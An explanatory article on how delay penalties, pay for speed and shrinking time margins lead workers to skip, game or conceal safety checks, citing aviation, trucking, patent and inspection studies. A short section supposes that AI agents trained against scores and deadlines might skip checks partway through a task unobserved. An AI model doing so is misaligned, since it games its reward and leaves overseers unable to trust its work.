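# How Performance Incentives and Deadline Pressure Lead to Skipped and Gamed Safety Checks

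## Why a safety check gets skipped

A safety check is a step in a job meant to find or prevent a hazard, such as inspecting a weld, testing a program before release, reading back a prescription or keeping to a speed limit. People skip these checks, rush them, or sign for them without doing them. Psychologists and accident investigators have studied the reasons for decades, mostly in cockpits, factories and hospitals. The three pressures that matter most here are the consequences of being late, punishment for errors that are discovered, and shrinking time to do the work. These pressures can also affect the staff who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems before release, and perhaps the systems themselves, which developers train and run against scores and deadlines.

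### One check before takeoff

Before a business jet takes off, its pilots should move the flight controls as far as they go in each direction to check that nothing binds. The check takes well under a minute and shows, among other things, whether the gust lock is still engaged. This device holds the control surfaces still against the wind while the aircraft is parked.

On 31 May 2014, the two pilots of a Gulfstream G-IV began their takeoff from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts, with the flight controls locked and without checking the controls first. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway into a ravine, and all seven people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined data from the aircraft's recorder. Its report, *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff Gulfstream Aerospace Corporation G-IV, N121JM*, found that the same pilots had failed to make a complete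 check before 98% of their previous 175 takeoffs in that aircraft.

They were an extreme case of a common problem. At the NTSB's request, the National Business Aviation Association compiled recorder data from 143,756 flights between 2013 and 2015. NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) reports that 15.62% of flights had only a partial check and 2.03% had no valid check. The accident frightened some crews, and the share of flights with no check fell from 2.80% before it to 1.47% after. But the combined rate of partial and missing checks hardly changed, at 17.66% up to the NTSB's final report and 17.58% in the three months that followed. The operators in the data were probably better than most, since only about one in a hundred operators had a data-monitoring programme at the time.

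Crews skip the check, even though it takes little effort, because they have to make that effort before every flight and it helps only on the rare flight when something is wrong. On all other flights, skipping it makes no difference. AVweb's *NTSB: G-IV Crash Was Preventable* reports the NTSB's explanation that crews who go a long time without finding a problem may come to regard the check differently.

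Managers also get clearer evidence about production than about safety. *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) argues that money and time put into production bring fairly certain results and quick, clear feedback, while feedback about safety is intermittent and often deceptive. A year without accidents may be the result of good checking or good luck. *On the difficulty of promoting workers' safety behaviour* (Zohar and Erev, 2007) traces workers' neglect of safety to a tendency to give too little weight to outcomes that are delayed, rare or uncertain, or that affect other people. The benefit of a safety check usually has all of these features.

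### Forgetting a check and deciding against it

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes errors, which are unintended actions or decisions, from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule or procedure. Errors include slips, in which a person has the right plan but accidentally does something else; lapses, in which they forget a step; and mistakes, in which they correctly carry out a wrong plan. Violations are rarely malicious, and HSE attributes most of them to a wish to get the job done efficiently.

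The Bedford crash probably involved both an error and a violation. Leaving the lock on looks like a lapse, but the NTSB's safety alert *Flight Control Locks* (2015) called the omission of the check intentional and habitual. This combination is typical, according to Reason's "Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour", a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. A violation often does no harm by itself, but it removes the protection against the next error.

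Reason distinguished errors from violations in his book *Human Error* (1990), and survey evidence supports the distinction. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) asked 520 drivers how often they did various wrong things at the wheel. The answers fell into three groups: violations, dangerous errors and harmless lapses. Violations became rarer with age but errors did not, which suggests that they have different causes. In *Driving errors, driving violations and accident involvement*, Parker, Reason and colleagues (1995) found the same three groups among more than 1,600 drivers, and of the three, violations predicted accidents. Both surveys relied on drivers' own reports.

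A fine or a bonus can change whether someone decides to skip a check, but it does little to stop them from forgetting it. Reason (1995), in *Understanding adverse events*, treated errors as problems of handling information and violations as problems of motivation, each needing its own remedy. Time pressure blurs this division because it gives people a reason to skip a check and also makes them more likely to forget it.

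Some violations are nearly unavoidable. British Rail forbade its shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. But sometimes the coupling was too short to reach unless the buffers were squeezed, and standing between the moving wagons was the only immediate way to do the job. Reason's chapter explains that workplaces get into this position by adding a prohibition after each accident, which narrows the range of permitted actions while the work stays the same. Shunters did die, so the rule had a purpose, but the railway needed longer couplings for them to be able to follow it. Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues add in *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006) that organisations tolerate violations because they often improve a system's output and mostly involve practices with limited consequences for safety.

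### Shortcuts, gaming and concealment

People evade checks in several ways. A shortcut means omitting, rushing or only partly completing a check to save time or effort. Most of the flights in NBAA's 17.66% involved partial checks, in which the crew moved some controls fully but not others. Gaming means improving the recorded result of a check without improving the safety it is meant to show. If an airline paid crews a bonus for a good score on NBAA's measure, a crew would be gaming it if they swept the controls just to get the movement recorded, without checking that the controls moved freely. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. Concealment means hiding or understating an error or a skipped check, as when a pilot keeps quiet about having forgotten the lock.

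One act can belong to more than one of these categories. Signing for an inspection that nobody did, for example, both hides a shortcut and improves the record. The categories still need separate names because a measure against one may encourage another. Harsher punishment for shortcuts, for instance, also gives people more reason to hide them.

### The trade-off behind a shortcut

In *The ETTO Principle*, the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel (2013) argues that people and organisations always trade the resources they spend preparing for an activity against the resources they spend doing it. He calls this the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off (ETTO) and treats shortcuts as one case of it. A surgeon, for example, should prepare before operating but would never operate if she had to prepare for every contingency. Safety checks are largely preparation, so people cut them back when output takes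 priority.

Hollnagel concludes from this that success and failure do not have separate origins, so we can learn a good deal by studying them together. An adjustment that gets an aircraft away on time one day can lead to an accident on another. This usefully corrects the idea that only careless people skip checks. However, the theory is loose, because almost any behaviour balances efficiency and thoroughness, and the principle alone cannot be used to predict when people will favour one over the other.

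### A rule for when the balance tips

Reason's chapter has a more definite account, which he calls the mental economics of violating. People weigh what they expect to gain from breaking a rule against what they expect it to cost. His balance sheet has entries such as saving time and meeting a deadline on one side, and accidents, injury and punishment on the other. For a check that competes with a deadline, the comparison comes down to an inequality. A person skips the check when

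D × Δp > q × S + r × L

D is the penalty a person faces for being late, such as a fine, lost pay or a reprimand. Δp is how much skipping the check lowers the chance of being late. q is the chance that someone catches the omission, and S is the sanction that follows. r is how much the person believes skipping the check raises the risk of an accident, and L is the loss that person would bear if one happened.

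In a hypothetical example, being late carries a penalty of 100 units, and skipping the check cuts the chance of being late by 40 percentage points. The expected gain from skipping is then 40 units. If the chance of being caught is 5% and the sanction is 200 units, the expected sanction is 10 units. If the person believes the risk of an accident is 1 in 100,000 and the loss from one would be 1,000,000 units, the expected accident loss is another 10. The expected gain of 40 exceeds the total expected loss of 20, so the person skips the check.

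| Invented case | Gain, D × Δp | Sanction, q × S | Accident, r × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight schedule (Δp = 0.4) | 40 | 10 | 10 | Skips |
| Same schedule, sanction doubled to 400 | 40 | 20 | 10 | Skips |
| Same schedule, detection raised to 0.2 | 40 | 40 | 10 | Checks |
| Wider time margin (Δp = 0.05) | 5 | 10 | 10 | Checks |

The time margin is the time allowed for a task minus the time it takes when every check is done. In the last row the margin is wider, so skipping the check hardly affects whether the person is late. The gain from skipping falls to 5 and the person makes the check, although the penalty for lateness and the sanction are unchanged. The tipping point with these numbers is a Δp of 0.2. Getting the same result on the tight schedule by punishment alone would require more than tripling the sanction, to above 600.

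A person may start skipping a check because the believed risk r has fallen, even though the real danger has not changed. On a moderate schedule, with Δp at 0.15, the gain from skipping is 15 and the expected cost is 20, so the person checks. If a run of uneventful shortcuts persuades them that the accident risk is nil, the expected cost drops to 10 and they skip. L covers only what the decision-maker stands to lose, so it includes dying in the crash for a pilot but not for a manager who shortens the turnaround at the gate.

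### How well people fit the rule

In Ananda von der Heyde's *Understanding the determinants of safety-related rule violations* (2015), engineering students ran a chemical plant in a simulation covering a year of 48 production weeks, and were told that their pay depended on output. They could start the plant with a safe eleven-step procedure or a more profitable eight-step one. After the first quarter, the eight-step procedure was banned because it could cause a deflagration (a rapid fire), and students caught using it in an audit lost that week's salary. The 144 students in the analysis still used it in an average of about 13 of the remaining 36 weeks.

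The students' behaviour only partly fits a calculation of costs and benefits. Consistent with one, students who knew the true odds of an audit broke the rule more than students who had vague information or none. But students also broke it more when the instructions presented their results as losses rather than gains, and more just after an audit, as if a second one could not follow so soon, and a calculation of costs and benefits does not explain either pattern. So q, like r, has to be the chance as the person perceives it, in this case the chance of detection. The accident was also fictitious, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people weigh a risk to their own lives.

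Evidence from real workplaces gives less support to the q × S term. Gray and Scholz, in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, studied inspections by the US workplace safety agency and predicted that 10% more inspections with penalties would cut accidents by 2%. But the probability of a penalty and its size had unequal effects, whereas in a simple product doubling either should have the same effect. Reason's chapter also reports a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform, in which supervision and punishment accounted for only 20% of the variation in rule-breaking. Four other factors accounted for 64%: the workers' expectation that they would break rules, the opportunity to work another way, their sense of their own skill, and the quality of planning. He concluded that tighter policing would bring only marginal gains. He may be right, but the 64% somewhat overstates how well the rival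 model explains rule-breaking, because the first factor is the workers' own prediction that they would break rules.

The rule also leaves out factors such as habit and professional pride. In the Bedford case, the NTSB named habitual noncompliance with checklists as a contributing factor, but not a late departure. The check would have taken the pilots seconds, and skipping it put their own lives at risk, so the rule wrongly predicts that they would have done it, unless they had come to believe the risk was practically zero or had stopped thinking about it. Professional pride, by contrast, encourages crews to do the check. Crews in NBAA's data made the full check on about 82% of flights, and it is hard to believe that fear of a sanction explains all of them.

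People can also forget a check when their attention narrows. The NTSB's alert links omitted steps to interruptions, distraction, time pressure and divided attention. Many people also never weigh whether to do the check. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) says that in routine work people "run risks, but they do not take them". A larger penalty has little effect on someone who is not making a decision. The inequality is best read as a guide to whom a change in incentives will influence, and in which direction.

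### Three terms from AI

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. A person sets the goal, and the agent chooses each action based on the result of the last one. It can therefore skip a check partway through the task without anyone watching that step.

In reinforcement learning, developers score a system's attempts at tasks and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If each extra step lowers the score, the system is training under a delay penalty. The score has no term for r × L unless the developers add one.

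A safety evaluation is a safety check that tests whether an AI system can or will do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack or break a rule it was given. Developers usually run it before release, sometimes with outside testers. The people who run it may have a launch date to meet.

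## What penalties for delay and pay for speed do to checking

A pilot either makes a particular check before takeoff or skips it, but in most jobs people divide a shift between producing and checking, and can do more or less of either. A manager who rewards output changes this division, even without mentioning checks, because workers now lose more pay for the time they spend checking. Rewarding the measurable part of a job draws effort away from the part that nobody measures, which economists call the multitask problem.

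Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the problem its standard mathematical form. Its opening example is a school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, which may lead them to drill the tested skills and neglect creative thinking. Factory workers paid a fixed sum per item may similarly make more items of worse quality, or neglect the machines they share.

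### A model of output and checking

A stripped-down version of their model has one worker and two tasks. The worker puts effort t1 into output and t2 into checking, and earns b1 for each unit of output effort and b2 for each unit of checking effort. The reward b2 need not be money. It can stand for professional pride, or for the sanction and the accident that the worker expects to avoid by checking. The effort costs the worker

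(t1² + t2²)/2 + g·t1·t2

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The number g, between 0 and 1, measures how much the two tasks interfere with each other, for example by using the same hours.

The worker adds effort to each task until the next small unit costs as much as it earns. The next unit of output effort costs t1 + g·t2, and the next unit of checking effort costs t2 + g·t1. So the worker settles where

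b1 = t1 + g·t2 and b2 = t2 + g·t1

The left-hand equation gives t1 = b1 − g·t2. Putting that into the other one gives b2 = t2 + g·b1 − g²·t2, and collecting the terms in t2 gives

t2 = (b2 − g·b1)/(1 − g²)

or zero if that is negative. The reward for output appears in the formula for checking with a minus sign, so a higher b1 means less checking whenever the tasks compete. The table takes g = 0.5 and holds b2 at 1.

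| Reward for output, b1 | Output effort, t1 | Checking effort, t2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 |

Doubling b1 from 1 to 2 triples output effort and stops checking, although the worker cares about checking as much as before. A manager who sees only the output will think the bonus is a great success. If the manager could also measure checking, raising b2 to 1.5 would bring it back to 0.67. Otherwise, the manager can adjust only b1.

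### When nobody can measure the checking

Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves reach a more extreme result for a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it. They assume that the contractor is content to work up to a certain amount without extra pay. On a fixed fee, he works that amount and does not mind how he divides his time between speed and care, so he follows the owner's wishes. Once the owner pays for punctuality, every hour of care costs him money, and he puts all his hours into finishing early. If a job done without any care is worthless, the owner does best to pay a fixed fee with no reward for punctuality.

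The all-or-nothing outcome depends on those assumptions, in particular that an hour of work is equally burdensome to the contractor whichever task he spends it on, and that he gets no reward for care. In the small model above, checking declines gradually. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude, without relying on the extreme case, that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for the tasks that compete with it.

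They use this to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include incentives for finishing on time, while commercial construction contracts often do. Commercial buildings are more standardised, so buyers can specify and monitor quality. They concede another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would nullify any agreed completion date.

### Piece rates and injuries

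If the model is right, workers on piece rates should have more accidents. Johansson, Rask and Stenberg (2010) reviewed 31 articles on piece rates and workers' health and safety, and 27 of them reported harm.

That count is less decisive than it looks. In *PROTOCOL*, their published plan for a stricter review, Albæk, Jeppesen and Viinholt (2022) point out that one of the 31 articles, on construction accidents, had no control group. Another compared textile workers, half of them on piece rates, with administrative staff, whose work differs in many other ways. The articles also came mostly from a few industries, especially transport, textiles and forestry, and the reviewers did not estimate the overall size of the effect.

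*Piece Rates and Workplace Injury* (2010) reports a similar pattern in survey data from several European countries. With controls for workplace hazards, type of job and worker effort, workers on piece rates were 5 percentage points more likely to be injured than other workers. Some of that gap may still come from differences in who takes piece-rate jobs. Albæk and colleagues explain that a better test follows the same workers through a change in how they are paid and compares them with a group whose pay system stays the same.

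Injury figures also do not show how the injuries happened. Workers on piece rates may get hurt because they leave off a guard or skip an inspection, which is the only cause the multitask model covers, but they may also get hurt because they work faster and longer and become exhausted.

### Truck drivers' pay

Most American long-haul truck drivers also earn a piece rate, paid by the mile, and many earn little or nothing for waiting, loading and unloading. Belzer, Rodriguez and Sedo (2002), in *Paying for Safety*, argued that this pay system encourages drivers to speed, neglect inspections and repairs, and work beyond the legal limit on hours. They tested the link between pay and crashes in three sets of data.

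| Data | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 100 trucking firms, 1998 | 10% more total compensation went with 9.2% fewer crashes |
| 11,540 drivers at one firm, J.B. Hunt, over two 13-month periods | One cent more base pay per mile went with an 11% lower crash risk |
| Survey of 247 drivers paid by the mile | A 10% higher mileage rate went with a fall in the yearly chance of a crash from 13.8% to 10.9% |

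The J.B. Hunt data are the most informative because the firm raised drivers' pay sharply partway through. Truck News' *Driver pay linked to safety* reports 1,535 crashes in the 13 months before the raise and 783 in the 13 months after. But Hunt also added a safety bonus at about the same time and promised to send drivers home within two weeks of a request, so the whole fall cannot be attributed to the raise. Better pay may also have attracted more careful drivers. Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, addressed part of this problem by studying drivers who worked for the firm both before and after the raise, which averaged 39.1%. Their crashes also fell, after allowing for experience.

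These results are about how much drivers earn, and they do not fit the multitask model well. In that model, a higher rate per mile is a higher b1, so it should have led to less care and more crashes. One likely reason it did not is that drivers work towards a target income, which the model leaves out. Belzer and colleagues estimated that drivers wanted to work longest, about 65 hours a week, at 31.4 cents a mile, and only about 51 hours at 42.1 cents. A well-paid driver can afford to stop and rest. He also has a better job to lose, which makes any sanction more serious.

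The data contain less evidence about paying for speed. Across the trucking firms, safety bonuses were significantly related to crashes, but production bonuses were not. In the driver survey, 62.8% said they faced a penalty for a late pickup or delivery, so the pressure is common. But none of the three studies compared drivers paid by the mile with similar drivers paid by the hour, which is the evidence most needed to support the argument against mileage pay. The studies do support the claim that low pay and long unpaid waits are bad for safety. *truck driver relative pay and motor carrier safety performance* also finds that carriers operating within one US state tend to have fewer crashes where drivers earn more relative to local household incomes.

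### Charging by the minute or at the deadline

How a delay penalty accumulates matters as well as its size. Some penalties grow with every minute of delay, like the time penalties some developers use when training AI systems. Others apply in full as soon as a deadline passes.

Suppose a check takes five minutes, and a crew expects to lose 20 units through sanctions and accidents if it skips the check. One employer charges the crew 2 units for each minute it is late. Another charges 100 units for missing the deadline, no matter how late the crew finishes.

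| Finish time with every check made | Gain from skipping, charge per minute | Gain from skipping, charge at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes early | 0 | 0 |
| 3 minutes late | 6 | 100 |
| 20 minutes late | 10 | 0 |

Under the charge per minute, a crew never gains as much as 20 units by skipping the check, so it always does the check. Under the deadline charge, a crew running 3 minutes late gains 100 units by skipping, so it skips the check. A crew running 20 minutes late gains nothing by skipping, because it has already lost the 100 units.

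A deadline charge also makes gambling attractive. A shortcut might save five minutes nine times out of ten but add an hour the tenth time because something goes wrong. For the crew running 3 minutes late, taking the shortcut raises the expected charge from 6 units to 12.6 under the charge per minute, but lowers it from 100 units to 10 under the deadline charge. The crew loses nothing more under the deadline charge if the shortcut fails, because the charge is the same for being an hour late as for being a minute late.

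A per-minute charge can encourage crews to skip checks if the rate is too high. Above 4 units a minute, the crew running 20 minutes late would gain more than 20 units by skipping the check. The pressure then falls on every crew that is running well behind, whereas a deadline puts it mainly on crews that might just make it. A crew that has missed its deadline has no reason to keep the delay short, which is good for checking but bad for punctuality. In practice, though, many late crews soon have another deadline to meet.

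### Firms that just meet their forecasts

Publicly traded companies face a deadline of this kind when they announce earnings. Analysts publish forecasts beforehand, and the share price tends to drop if a company falls short. Managers who expect to narrowly miss the forecast therefore have a strong reason to raise reported profit slightly.

Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel compared workplace injuries at US firms using financial data and records from the federal workplace safety agency. *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* (Magelssen, 2017) reports their main finding that firms that met or just beat analysts' forecasts had an injury rate about 12% higher than other firms. The researchers found signs that these firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes safety training and oversight, and had asked employees to do more work. Ozel suggested that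 overworked employees might inadvertently ignore safety procedures.

The pattern was weaker in heavily unionised industries, at firms with many government contracts and in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation. An injury or safety lapse is likely to cost the firm more in each of these cases, so the differences are consistent with managers trading safety against earnings. They are harder to explain if firms that just meet their forecasts simply happen to do more dangerous work. But the researchers did not observe managers making this trade-off, and they counted injuries, not skipped checks.

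### The day-care fine

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a penalty for lateness that made people try less hard to be on time, unlike the penalties discussed so far. The study covered ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. From the fifth week until the start of the seventeenth, six randomly chosen centres fined parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for arriving ten or more minutes late.

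| Average late pickups per centre each week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness about doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini's preferred explanation is that parents learned from the fine that the worst consequence of lateness was a small charge, and still knew this after the fine ended. Before the fine, they did not know what a centre might do if they were late too often, and could imagine it excluding their child. Another explanation is that parents had felt a duty to the teachers, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. At 10 shekels, it was cheaper than a babysitter, who cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

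The same researchers have replicated this result once. In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) again introduced a 10-shekel fine at six of ten centres, and lateness rose again. This time they recorded individual families, and the increase was larger among those who had often been late before the fine.

A fine can also reduce lateness. The French town of Asnières-sur-Seine began fining late parents at its 32 children's centres in 2013. It charged between 1 and 10 euros per quarter-hour, depending on family income, and warned that it could exclude the children of persistent offenders. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d’une sanction*, estimated that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96, or nearly 40%. They credit the rising charge, the threat of exclusion, a year of consultation with parents and a campaign that stressed respect for the staff.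 The town did all of this at once, so nobody can say which part worked. There was also no control group, and the figure for 2012 was extrapolated from 11 centres.

Neither study involved safety checks, and an employer has more power over a worker than a day-care centre has over a parent. The studies matter here because treating a penalty as a simple cost assumes that a fine adds to the total penalty people expect. A fine can lower that total if people had feared something worse or felt an obligation. If a hospital introduced a small fixed charge for skipping a check, staff might treat it as the price of skipping. Similarly, a modest fine for delay might relieve time pressure if workers had previously feared for their jobs.

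### The dispute over goals

Targets can distort work even when no money depends on them. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), by Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, argued that managers set specific, difficult goals too freely, and that these goals narrow people's attention and encourage risk-taking and cheating. One of its examples was the Pinto, a car that Ford wanted on sale by 1970, weighing under 2,000 pounds and costing under $2,000. According to the paper, managers kept to the schedule by signing off on safety checks that nobody had performed.

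Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, the psychologists who developed goal-setting theory, replied the same year in *Has Goal Setting Gone Wild, or Have Its Attackers Abandoned Good Scholarship?* They accused the critics of relying on anecdotes and misrepresenting earlier research, and cited many studies in which specific, difficult goals improved performance. They argued that goals went wrong when people chose or managed them badly, and that goal-setting researchers had already written about these pitfalls.

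Locke and Latham were right about the anecdotes. The Pinto is a particularly weak example, because the legal scholar Gary Schwartz had argued in 1991 that much of the popular story about it was a myth. But the critics also had experiments. Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004) asked people to make words from sets of letters and report their own scores. People who missed a specific goal overstated their scores more often than people who had tried to do their best, especially if they had only just missed it. A deadline charge creates the same temptation for a crew running three minutes late.

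Both sides accept that goals improve performance on the tasks they cover. They disagree about whether neglect of other tasks comes from misusing goals or is a normal result of using them. Studies that measure only performance on the goal cannot settle this. The multitask model supports the critics' view, because the worker in it neglects checking without being dishonest or badly managed. A defender of goals could answer that the manager should also set a goal for safety. That amounts to raising b2, and it works only if someone can measure the checking.

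### Paying less for speed

The most direct remedy is to weaken the reward for speed. In the small model, cutting b1 from 2 back to 1 raises checking from zero to 0.67 but reduces output effort by two-thirds. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the checks prevent. An employer who does not pay for most of that harm will set b1 too high.

Lower output does not always hurt the employer. Freeman and Kleiner (2005) studied a large American shoe manufacturer that gave up piece rates. Its workers became less productive, but its profits rose, partly because it paid less in workers' compensation.

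Trucking firms could keep the mileage rate and also pay drivers for their other work. Belzer and colleagues found that the average driver did 3.6 hours of unpaid work on a typical 906-mile trip. If firms paid for that time, drivers would no longer inspect their brakes for free. *Safe Rates and Unpaid Labor* (2020) reports that drivers who earned something for non-driving duties worked fewer hours, probably because they reached their target income sooner. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show an effect on inspections or crashes. US regulators have mostly relied on limits to working hours, now enforced with electronic logging devices, and have left pay alone.

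### Giving the checks to someone else

An employer can keep rewarding speed if a different person does the checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should group easily measured tasks into one job and hard-to-measure tasks into another, with stronger incentives in the first. In the small model, a producer with b1 = 2 still puts in 2 units of output effort. A separate checker, who has b2 = 1 and earns nothing for output, puts in 1 unit of checking, where the single worker put in none. The employer gets more checking and the same output, but has to pay a second wage.

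This remedy suits checks that a second person can make separately from the work, such as inspecting a weld. It helps little with a truck driver's speed, which only the driver can control. Holmstrom and Milgrom also conclude that each task should be one person's responsibility. This seems to count against having two people make the same check, but their model leaves out the possibility that the second person catches what the first missed, so it is a poor guide on that point.

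A fixed salary also protects checkers only from incentives in their own pay. Their manager may still have a deadline, and may decide how many inspectors to employ and how long each has for the job. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that firms about to miss a forecast can cut discretionary spending, which includes spending on inspectors and training.

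## What shrinking time margins do to checking

An inspector on a fixed salary with no bonus still needs enough time to inspect. Managers shrink the time margin when they trim a timetable or add jobs to a shift without adding hours.

Suppose a mechanic has 60 minutes for a job that takes 40 minutes of work and 12 minutes of checks, which leaves a margin of 8 minutes. If her manager cuts the allowance to 55 minutes, she can still finish everything with 3 minutes to spare. If the manager cuts it to 48, she is 4 minutes short. She can do the 40 minutes of work in 36, drop a third of the checks, or pass doubtful results without investigating them.

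Checks come under pressure well before the average margin reaches zero, because the job takes longer on some days than others. If it takes anywhere from 42 to 62 minutes, with every length equally likely, the average is still 52.

| Time allowed | Average margin | Jobs that overrun |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 8 minutes | 10% |
| 55 minutes | 3 minutes | 35% |
| 50 minutes | −2 minutes | 60% |

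If the allowance is 55 minutes, a manager who plans by the average job time expects 3 minutes to spare, but the mechanic runs out of time on more than a third of her jobs.

### Truck drivers who lost their unrecorded hours

The US limits truck drivers' hours to reduce crashes caused by fatigue. *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) cites an estimate that fatigued drivers are involved in up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes. Drivers used to record their hours in paper logbooks, so those running late could drive past the limit and record fewer hours than they had worked. From 18 December 2017, the Department of Transportation required nearly all truck drivers to use electronic logging devices, which are harder to falsify. Strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018.

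Drivers who had relied on unrecorded hours now had less time to cover their miles, and most of them were paid by the mile. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) studied how these drivers responded in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Their comparison group was eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them.

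The researchers also published simple before-and-after counts in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*

| Carriers | Weekly unsafe-driving violations, 2017 to 2018 | Weekly crashes, 2017 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | Up 43.4%, from 248 to 356 | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Up 18.6% | Up by a similar amount |
| Large carriers | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, not statistically significant |

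The mandate improved compliance with the limit on hours, but drivers recovered the time by breaking other safety rules. Inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6% of inspections of owner-operators before the mandate and in 6.0% under strict enforcement. Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices* reports that, by the study's estimates, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer hours violations but 26% more violations for speeding, following too closely and other unsafe driving.

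A police campaign against speeding probably doesn't explain the increase, because it should also have caught the large carriers' drivers, whose violations rose much less. A busier freight market is another possible explanation, but the researchers found no improvement in crashes among small carriers relative to large ones even after accounting for shipment volumes, newly registered carriers and the number of inspections. They claimed only some evidence that crashes rose, but even a flat crash rate was a poor result for a rule that the department had expected to prevent 1,844 crashes a year.

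### Patent examiners with fewer hours

People who read documents for a living can't speed up as easily as drivers can, so when they have less time they tend to search less. Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office search earlier inventions for a reason to reject an application, and they spend an average of 19 hours on each application. With each promotion, the office cuts the time an examiner is allowed per application, typically by 10 to 15%. The most senior examiners get about half as long as the most junior, although they all apply the same legal standard.

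Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions and found that they scrutinised applications less and granted more of them afterwards. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that the data covered 1.4 million applications, and that examiners at grade 14 of the federal pay scale had a 29% higher grant rate than those at grade 7.

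The researchers compared examiners with their own earlier records, so the result cannot be explained simply by lenient examiners getting promoted. Promotion could still change examiners in other ways, such as by making them more confident or loosening their supervision. Growing experience is a less likely explanation, because experience builds gradually while the time allowance drops on promotion.

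The patent study is useful here because the employer changed the time allowed but kept the standard the same, which rarely happens so cleanly in safety work. The stakes are lower than in safety checks, though, because a bad patent only costs money.

### Food inspectors near the end of the day

In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) could observe the time pressure on each restaurant safety inspection they studied. They analysed 12,017 inspections of 3,399 establishments by 86 inspectors in Alaska, Lake County in Illinois, and Camden County in New Jersey. Inspectors usually finish an inspection they have started, because stopping would mean travelling back the next day, and their departments discourage overtime.

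The researchers estimated when each inspection would end by adding the length of the establishment's previous inspection to the start time. They classed an inspection as one that might prolong the shift if its estimated end was later than the inspector's usual finishing time. Inspectors cited 5.07% fewer violations in these inspections. They also cited 3.15% fewer with each successive inspection in a day, which the researchers attributed to fatigue.

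Both figures come from comparing visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, so they are not explained by some inspectors being stricter or some kitchens being dirtier than others. Inspectors were also not saving easy visits for last, since establishments whose inspections might prolong the shift had averaged 3.1 violations on the previous visit, compared with 2.3 for the others.

However, the shift-end result stops being statistically significant when the researchers control for each hour of the day. They consider this unsurprising, since shifts tend to end at similar times, but it means the data cannot cleanly separate the effect of inspectors hurrying to get home from the effect of something else that happens in the late afternoon.

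The effect is also modest. The average inspection turned up 2.42 violations, and 5.07% of that is about 0.12, or one missed violation in every eight such inspections. The published version of the study, Ibanez and Toffel's *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, gives a larger figure of 11% more violations cited. That figure also assumes a doubling of inspectors' tendency to become stricter after visiting a bad kitchen, so it greatly overstates what extra time alone would achieve.

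For patent examiners and food inspectors, an unfinished check counts as a pass. The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner who finds no reason to reject it must grant it. A food inspector needs evidence to cite a violation. Having less time therefore leads to more passes, even if nobody decides to be lenient. If an application could not pass until the examiner had completed every step, having less time would instead lead to a backlog, which managers would notice.

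### Checks that lapse without a deadline

Checking can also decline over a shift when no deadline is near. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time off From Work*, studied three years of hand-washing data from 4,157 caregivers in 35 US hospitals. Devices on soap and sanitiser dispensers read the caregivers' badges. PSNet's 2015 entry on the paper reports that compliance fell from about 43% in the first hour of a 12-hour shift to 35% in the last, and fell further on more intense shifts.

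The drop in hand washing, almost a fifth, is much larger than the effect of one more inspection on a food inspector. Ibanez and Toffel note that hand washing is a secondary and mostly unobserved task, while finding violations is an inspector's main job. Tired people may save their effort for the main job. But fatigue and lack of time both increase over a busy shift, and these data do not separate them well. Caregivers also missed more than half of their opportunities to wash their hands in the first hour, when they were fresh.

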